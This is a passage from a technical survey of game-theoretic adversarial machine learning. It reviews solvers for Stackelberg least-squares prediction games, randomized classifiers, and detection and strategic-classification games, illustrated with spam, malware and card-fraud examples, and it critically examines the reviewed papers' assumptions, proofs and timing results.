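Wang and colleagues removed the search in 2021. They made the guess one of the unknowns and solved a single semidefinite program:

maximise μ over μ and λ, subject to A − μB + λC having no negative eigenvalues.

The matrices A, B and C depend only on the data and γ, and the largest μ is the lowest achievable loss. In tests, the search had needed about 30 programs of nearly the same size. Its convergence proof also assumed that each program was solved exactly, but real solvers return approximate solutions, and the errors might build up.

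The same paper then reduced the remaining semidefinite program to a much smaller second-order cone program. After a change of coordinates, the matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and in its last row and column, so the eigenvalue condition splits into short inequalities, about two for each feature. Each iteration of a standard solver then takes work proportional to d, compared with d³ for the semidefinite program. Finding the new coordinates, however, requires computing all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with d + 1 rows. This takes time roughly proportional to d³, and for large d it takes longer than solving the cone program.

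### Least squares on a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided the decomposition by replacing w and α with

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The attacked prediction, which was a fraction in the old variables, is linear in the new ones:

p = (√γ/2) w̃·x + ((1 + α̃)/2) z.

The new variables also satisfy

‖w̃‖² + α̃² = (4α + (α − 1)²)/(α + 1)² = 1,

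so they lie on a sphere of radius 1. The whole game becomes

min Σᵢ ( (√γ/2) w̃·xᵢ + (α̃/2) zᵢ − (yᵢ − zᵢ/2) )², subject to ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1.

The learner converts the solution back with w = √γ w̃/(1 − α̃). Zero weights correspond to α̃ = −1, and α̃ = 1 would require infinite weights. The theorem therefore assumes that some finite w is best, an assumption that can fail if the attackers want correct predictions.

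In the one-example problem, the sphere is a circle and the loss is (w̃/2 − 1)². The loss on the circle is lowest at w̃ = 1, where it equals ¼. This point converts back to w = 1, as before.

Mathematicians already had a test for the global minimum of a quadratic function on a sphere, even though a sphere is not a convex set. If r is the vector (w̃, α̃), the loss is r·Hr + 2g·r plus a constant. A point r on the sphere is a global minimum exactly when there is a number λ for which (H + λI)r = −g and H + λI has no negative eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the point w̃ = 1 meets both conditions with λ = ¼. The opposite point, w̃ = −1, has a loss of 2.25, the highest on the circle, and satisfies the equation with λ = −¾ but fails the eigenvalue condition.

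The fastest solver in the 2022 paper is a Krylov method. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by H, and after each multiplication finds the best point on the sphere among combinations of the vectors produced so far. Multiplying by H only requires multiplying by the data table and its transpose, so the solver can skip every zero entry. If the table has N nonzero entries, a suitable method comes within ε of the lowest loss in time proportional to N/√ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The researchers also tried a version of Newton's method that moves along the sphere, but it was slower and has no guarantee of reaching the global minimum.

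#### Two copies of the solution

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, kept the sphere but changed the solver. Their splitting method, known as ADMM, works with two copies of the solution. One copy minimises the loss without having to lie on the sphere, the other must lie on it, and a penalty of strength ρ draws them together. Each iteration has three steps:

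- Update the free copy by solving a system of linear equations.
- Subtract the accumulated disagreement from the free copy and divide the result by its length, which gives the copy on the sphere.
- Add the remaining difference between the copies to the accumulated disagreement.

The linear equations have the same matrix, H + (ρ/2)I, in every iteration. The solver factorises it once and reuses the factors, so later iterations take little computation. On the wine data, the loss was close to its minimum within 20 iterations for ρ between 5 and 50.

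The method can settle at a point that is not a global minimum, although Wei and colleagues argue that it cannot. In the one-example problem, if it starts at w̃ = −1 with ρ = 10 and no accumulated disagreement, it stays there, at the worst point on the circle. In their proof, Wei and colleagues treat the slope equation as sufficient and leave out the eigenvalue condition. The flaw may seldom matter in practice, because the example requires an exactly aligned starting point. On the wine, insurance and apartment data, the method's losses matched those of the cone program to within 0.01 percent.

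### Running times

The real data sets in these papers have few samples, few features, or both. Besides the insurance and wine data, they include 372 apartment sales with 107 features and 52,397 blog posts with 281. On the blog data, the single semidefinite program took about a twentieth as long as the bisection search, and the cone program took about a fiftieth of that. The larger tests used artificial data. The table gives times in seconds, and the cone program's times include the eigenvalue decomposition.

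| Source | Examples × features | Nonzero entries | Bisection | One semidefinite program | Cone program | Sphere, Krylov | Sphere, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,000 × 2,000 | All | 7,496 | 178 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 3,000 × 6,000 | All | – | 8,769 | 13.1 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 × 10,000 | All | – | – | 97.4 | 3.07 | – |
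| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | – | – | 991 | 0.037 | – |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 10,000 × 10,000 | All | – | – | 30.1 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | – | – | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.1% | – | – | 467 | 1.05 | 26.2 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 90,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | – | – | 490 | 2.78 | 8.97 |

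The 2021 paper reports a speed-up of more than 20,000 times over bisection, excluding the time spent on the decomposition. With that time included, the speed-up in the first row is about 9,700 times, which still cuts the run time from two hours to less than a second. In the 2022 test with sparse data, the decomposition took 912 of the cone program's 991 seconds, so avoiding it saved more time than any other change.

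The case for the splitting method is weaker. On sparse data, it was faster than the Krylov method only when 0.01 percent of the entries were nonzero, and even then it was slower on the largest problems with more examples than features. With 30,000 features, 0.01 percent means about three nonzero features per example. At 0.1 percent, or about thirty features per example, which is closer to a short email, the Krylov method was 25 times as fast. For the same size and sparsity, the Krylov method took 0.037 seconds in the 2022 paper but 1.35 seconds on a newer computer in the 2026 paper. Unless the two groups used different settings, the splitting method's lead of less than a second is hard to trust.

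### Does the solution recover the true weights?

A fast solver finds the weights that best fit the training data, but these may differ from the true weights. Li and Liu (2024) proved in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* that the learned weights approach the true weights as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the inputs and the attackers' targets are independent draws from a normal distribution, that there are fewer features than examples, and that each label equals the true model's prediction for the altered input, plus noise. The last assumption does not suit spam, because editing a message changes its score but not whether it is spam.

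### What the solution needs, and what spam and malware lack

The exact solution depends on a linear model, squared losses for both players, a quadratic editing cost and an attacker who is free to make any change. Linearity is the easiest condition to meet, since many spam filters and the Android malware detector Drebin are linear. Bishop and colleagues describe a kernel version, but it finds only the best classifier among combinations of the training inputs, which may not be the best overall. It also assumes that the attacker can reach every point in the kernel's feature space, which is false for the Gaussian kernel.

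Squared losses fit spam poorly. A spam message with the label 1 and a score of 5 gives the learner an error of 16, although the filter correctly blocks it. The attacker's loss is even less realistic, because it penalises scores below the target. The message (1, 0) scores −2 and already gets through, but if the target is 0 and γ is 25, the attacker adds "free" and "winner" to raise its score to −1. A spammer would leave the message alone, and an insurance customer would be unlikely to pay to have a low quote raised to the target.

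All of these algorithms depend on the form of the attacker's quadratic cost. If the cost is γ times the square of a norm of the change other than the Euclidean one, the attacked prediction is still a weighted average, with the dual norm of w in place of its length. But α and w are then no longer linked by the single quadratic equation that the algorithms use. If each changed word has a fixed cost, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacked prediction is not a weighted average either.

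The least realistic condition is that the attacker can make any change. A message with features (2, 0) has a score of 1. To pull it towards 0 with γ = 25, the attacker changes the features to (1.94, −0.08), which would require a negative frequency of "winner". The attacks on Drebin showed that malware authors face even tighter limits. Under such limits, no single formula gives the attacker's best response for all inputs, and the reduction to a sphere fails.

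The learner must also know each training example's target and the editing cost γ. For spam, the targets are easy to guess, but Brückner and colleagues could not estimate a similar cost parameter from past mail. Bishop and colleagues concede that data providers' motives may often be unknown, and they consider worst-case assumptions well suited to spam. None of the experiments with these exact solvers used spam or malware, so nobody has measured how much accuracy a filter designed for this assumed attacker would lose against a real one.

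## Randomised classifiers and attackers with their own aims, 2016–2026

Unlike the original games, a penalty that replaces a worst-case attacker limits the learner to one fixed classifier, which an attacker can study, and gives the attacker no aim except to raise the learner's loss. The exact least-squares methods gave the attacker its own target but still produced a single classifier. From 2016, researchers worked on games with random moves, realistic aims or both, and looked for versions that a computer could still solve at a useful size.

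### Drawing a filter at random

Suppose an email provider has two spam filters. Filter A relies mainly on the word "free" and filter B on "winner", and a spammer has time to disguise only one of the words. The table shows how much spam each filter catches:

| Filter | Spammer disguises "free" | Spammer disguises "winner" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 30% |

A spammer who knows that the provider always uses A will disguise "free", so A guarantees catching only 20 percent of the spam. B guarantees 30 percent. If the provider instead picks a filter at random for each message, using A with probability p, it catches 80 − 60p percent when the spammer disguises "free" and 30 + 60p percent when the spammer disguises "winner". At p = 5/12, it catches 55 percent either way. The spammer may know the probabilities but has to choose a disguise before the filter is picked. Averaging the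 weights of A and B would not have this effect, because it produces another fixed filter.

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò and colleagues added random moves to the Nash game of Brückner and colleagues. The learner chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and the attacker does the same for each feature of each message. With many features, the score is roughly normally distributed. If 1 − y·score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected hinge loss is

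μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. This is a smooth function of the means and standard deviations, so the extragradient method still applies.

The tests covered pairs of handwritten digits, spam from the TREC 2007 collection and malware in PDF files. The attacker knew the classifier and made the most damaging change within a limit, rather than the change the equilibrium prescribes. With thresholds set to flag 1 percent of legitimate examples, the randomised classifier matched the deterministic Nash support vector machine on one digit pair and Teo and colleagues' worst-case machine on the other. On spam, only the randomised classifier and the worst-case machine resisted the attack better than an ordinary support vector machine. On PDF files, both were clearly more robust but detected slightly less malware without an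 attack. In 2012, the worst-case machine had performed much worse than the Nash version on later mail, so the ranking depends on whether the test uses a deliberate attack or ordinary changes in the mail. Rota Bulò and colleagues tuned every classifier on simulated attacks of increasing strength, which makes the results weaker evidence about unforeseen attacks.

Randomness is unlikely to explain these gains. The expected hinge loss and the learner's penalty both rise with σ, so the learner always does best with the smallest spread allowed, which in the experiments was a variance of one millionth. Mixing helps in the table above because the table counts caught messages, whereas under a convex loss the average filter's loss is no higher than the expected loss of a random draw around it. The game also capped the average weights, and caps had already made the Android malware detector Drebin harder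 to evade. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to more even weights and leave open what role the probability distributions play.

### The debate over mixed neural networks

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, counted errors instead of using a convex loss. Their attacker faces a limit on each change and a small penalty, either for every input it alters or for the distance it moves them. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides use fixed strategies. The attacker's best plan is to move only the inputs that are close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it. This leaves a strip on the spam side with no spam in it, so the learner should now label that strip legitimate. Once it does, the attacker has a better plan than its old one.

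They also proved that randomly mixing two classifiers can improve on any fixed classifier in this game. The mixture uses the fixed classifier most of the time and otherwise a second one, which is the best response to the attack on the first. To build such a mixture, they trained one network by adversarial training and a second, in the ordinary way, on images altered to fool the first, then used the first with probability 0.8. On CIFAR-10 the mixture classified 55 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Without an attack, the figures were 80 and 83 percent.

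The 55 percent is almost certainly too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as vulnerable as the adversarially trained network tested alone, it would then classify about 42 percent of the images correctly. Even if the second network made no mistakes, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6 percent. The attack used in the test had access to both networks but did less damage than this. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual gradient attacks can fail against mixtures for reasons unrelated to robustness. Using an attack designed for mixtures, they found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks.

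Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomise as well. They proved that the lowest error a randomising learner can guarantee then equals the highest error a randomising attacker can guarantee, so the order of moves makes no difference. The theorem holds for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the count of errors. Approximate equilibria therefore exist, but the proof gives no efficient way to find them.

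For a fixed list of L classifiers, the learner's problem is convex in the mixing probabilities. If the exact attack can be computed and the loss is at most 1, a gradient method comes within 2√(L/T) of the best mixture after T steps. With four classifiers, 1,600 steps bring it within 0.1. Finding the exact attack is usually NP-hard, however, so for images Meunier and colleagues used a short gradient search. Their mixtures were more than 1 percentage point more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network. This gain is small for the extra training time, since training took about 4, 8 and 12 times as long with two, three and four networks. They said it was difficult to draw precise conclusions from experiments that need so much computation.

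Their introductory example also has a simpler solution than mixing. Half of the data lie at x = 0 with label −1, and the rest are split equally between x = −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. Two linear classifiers each have an error of 1 under attack, while an equal mixture of the two has an error of ¾. A classifier that labels everything −1 does better than the mixture, with an error of ½, because no attack can change its output.

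Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that with two classes, any random classifier can be matched or beaten by a fixed one. Let q(x) be the probability that a random filter blocks message x, and suppose the best edit to a spam message reduces q to 0.3. The message then gets through 70 percent of the time. A fixed filter that blocks whenever q(x) exceeds a threshold t lets the message through if t is at least 0.3, which is true of 70 percent of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to legitimate mail. The random filter's error is therefore the average error of these fixed filters, so at least one of them does as well. Randomising helps only when the learner cannot use that fixed filter, for example because its filters must be linear.

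*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a more practical way to convert a random classifier into a fixed one. The learner makes t random draws once, keeps them, and labels each input by majority vote. If t is on the order of the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker, then with high probability the fixed classifier's loss under attack is closely related to the random one's, but every prediction needs t evaluations.

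A learner can also limit the game to known methods. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) selects a finite set of existing attacks and defences, which makes the game a table like the one for filters A and B. Linear programming then finds the best probabilities for choosing among the defences in polynomial time. This mixture of defences has a guarantee only against the listed attacks and their mixtures, so a new attack can do more damage.

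### Reward and the risk of detection

Randomness has a clearer purpose when the attacker decides how much to risk. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let an attacker choose any behaviour v from a finite set V. The attacker always receives a reward R(v), and loses c if the learner flags v. The learner's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, minus a penalty for flagging normal users. Their behaviour follows a known distribution and does not change in response to the classifier.

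The learner may use any classifier at all, so there are 2 to the power |V| of them. Payoffs depend only on the probability π(v) that the learner flags each behaviour. At equilibrium, every behaviour that the attacker uses must give the same value of

R(v) − cπ(v),

or the attacker would abandon the less profitable ones. More rewarding behaviour must therefore have a higher chance of detection. A learner can produce any such pattern by drawing a random threshold and flagging every behaviour whose reward reaches it. That leaves |V| + 1 classifiers to consider. With ten yes-or-no features, the number falls from more than 10³⁰⁸ to 1,025.

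In one of their examples, users access a valuable server up to 100 times. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the learner loses 140 for each false alarm. Within the range that the attacker uses, 30 more accesses gain 30 but raise the chance of detection by 25 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.25 × 120 = 30, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one count to another. The attacker copies the pattern of normal use within this range, so that at each count there are seven attackers for every six normal users. Flagging that count gains the learner 7 × 120 = 840 from the attackers and loses it 6 × 140 = 840 in false alarms, so the learner has no reason to change its probabilities either.

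The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms harm the learner without benefiting the attacker. The learner's loss from false alarms depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change the attacker's choices. This makes the game zero-sum, and a linear program can then solve it. The learner's equilibrium strategy also maximises its worst-case payoff, which protects it against irrational attackers. The earlier argument for replacing a random filter with a fixed one fails here, because the attacker's best response changes with the threshold.

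Dritsoula and colleagues also tested how much a second feature helped the learner. It helped clearly while the attacker was unaware of it, but most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker knew about it and adapted.

Their model suits malicious apps, which can earn money before an app store removes them, but not ordinary spam filtering, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. The detection cost must also be the same for every behaviour, so the model cannot represent fines that grow with the size of a fraud.

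### One parameter for each type of attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removed both restrictions. An attacker who chooses behaviour v gains u(v) if undetected and loses d(v) if caught, and both amounts can vary freely with v. There can be several types of attacker, and the learner knows only how common each type is.

Suppose the learner wants to limit one type's expected gain to G. It must flag each behaviour often enough that

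(1 − π(v))u(v) − π(v)d(v) ≤ G.

The lowest probability that achieves this is

π(v) = max(0, (u(v) − G)/(u(v) + d(v))).

With several types, the learner calculates this probability for each and uses the largest. It therefore chooses only one number G per type, however many possible inputs there are. Its worst-case payoff is a concave function of these numbers, so any local maximum is global. In training, the learner replaces the average over all possible inputs with an average over a sample and solves a linear program whose size depends on the sample. It does not have to estimate the distribution of normal behaviour separately.

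Their main illustration uses 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172 percent were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated attacker who gains the transaction amount A if undetected and nothing otherwise. The formula becomes π = 1 − G/A for amounts above G. Blocking an honest transaction costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the transaction's amount. With ℓ = 0.006, the bank flags a €700 transaction about 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a G of roughly €70. With ℓ = 0.074, it flags the same transaction about 10 percent of the time.

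In this case the game reduces to finding a percentile. Raising G by €1 costs the bank €1 for each fraud but saves it ℓ euros on each honest transaction above G. The best G is therefore the amount at which a share 0.00172/(0.99828ℓ) of honest transactions is larger than G. That share is about 29 percent for ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3 percent for ℓ = 0.074. The general training program took at most 15 minutes on a laptop.

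A harder test had four types of attacker, random payoffs and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 different inputs. Samples of only 100 were enough for nearly optimal payoffs. When the learner instead updated its parameters after each input, the parameters came close to their best values within 10,000 rounds. Adding types of attacker slowed this learning, but adding features barely did.

This efficiency depends on assuming that the attacker can choose any input, without having to start from an existing message or program. Limits on editing were a large part of the difficulty in the evasion games. The learner must also know the payoffs, at least for the inputs in its sample. The card example uses only the transaction amount, and Roussillon and Loiseau do not present it as ready for use.

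### When honest people adapt too

Loan applicants and job seekers also change their features to get a favourable decision, whether or not they deserve one. Researchers call this setting strategic classification. Worst-case surrogates handle this setting badly because they model deserving applicants as trying to be rejected.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, adapted the hinge loss to people with different aims. Let s = w·x + b be the score, let ε be the largest change a person will make, and let z be +1 for someone who wants a higher score and −1 for someone who wants a lower one. In the notation of the earlier sections, their loss is

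max(0, 1 − y(s + zε‖w‖\*)).

If everyone wants to be misclassified, z = −y and the formula gives the robust hinge loss for per-sample budgets. If all senders want their mail delivered, z is −1 for everyone. The two losses differ greatly for honest senders. For example, the two-word filter blocks a legitimate message with a score of 1. If its sender has a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the robust loss is 4.5, because it assumes the sender will raise the score to 3.5, while the strategic loss is 0, because it assumes the sender will lower the score to −1.5.

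The new loss may no longer be convex, because it can contain the negative of a norm. When everyone wants the same outcome and the constant b carries no penalty, the learner can train an ordinary support vector machine and then adjust b, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game with a linear attacker. If people's aims differ, no single adjustment to b is enough, and the learner must also know or estimate each person's aim.

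### The case for and against a zero-sum attacker

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that even an attacker who only wants errors may need a different objective from the learner's. Adversarial training usually lets the attacker maximise the training loss, which is an upper bound on the error, but raising an upper bound need not cause an error. Suppose one change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two wrong classes 0.3 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and the wrong ones 0.5 and 0.05. Only the second change causes an error, but the usual loss, −log of the correct class's probability, is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker who maximises the loss chooses the first.

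Robey and colleagues had the attacker maximise the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, while the learner still minimised its usual loss. Their networks were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, and did not lose robustness late in training as standard ones often do. The change makes no difference for a linear classifier with two classes, because lowering the score of the correct class is then the only way to cause an error.

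In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023), Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues criticised the training procedure instead. They proved that alternating best responses can fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a zero-sum game with a unique, robust equilibrium. For example, suppose a weak feature averages 0.1 in spam and −0.1 in legitimate mail, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the learner gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers the spam average to −0.2. The learner responds with a negative weight, the attacker raises the average to 0.4, and the cycle starts again. The regularised surrogate is more reliable here than playing out the game, because it avoids the cycle by minimising the worst-case loss directly. A weight of size |w| gains 0.1|w| from the feature's average but lets the attacker remove 0.3|w|, so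 the best weight is zero.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied similar alternation to language models, training one model both to write harmful prompts and to defend against them. They proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to any prompt, but nobody can guarantee that networks of this kind will reach one. Their defenders resisted attacks better than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

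The main argument for assuming a zero-sum attacker is that the learner needs to know only what attackers can do, not what they want. A classifier designed around particular aims can fail badly if attackers have different ones. In the card game with G at €70, for example, the bank never flags a smaller payment, so a thief who wants only to check that a stolen card works could make small payments without risk.

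A zero-sum attacker can make the learner too cautious. The attacker in the worst-case Stackelberg filter also disguised legitimate mail as spam, but a zero-sum game does not require this. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) lets the attacker alter only spam and limits the average squared change, while the learner must keep its false-alarm rate below a set level. The share of spam caught and the share missed always add up to 1, so the players' interests are exactly opposed. For normally distributed data, finding each player's best response is a convex problem. Farokhi looks for an equilibrium by solving the two problems in turn, though a result by Balcan and colleagues shows that this procedure can cycle in other games.
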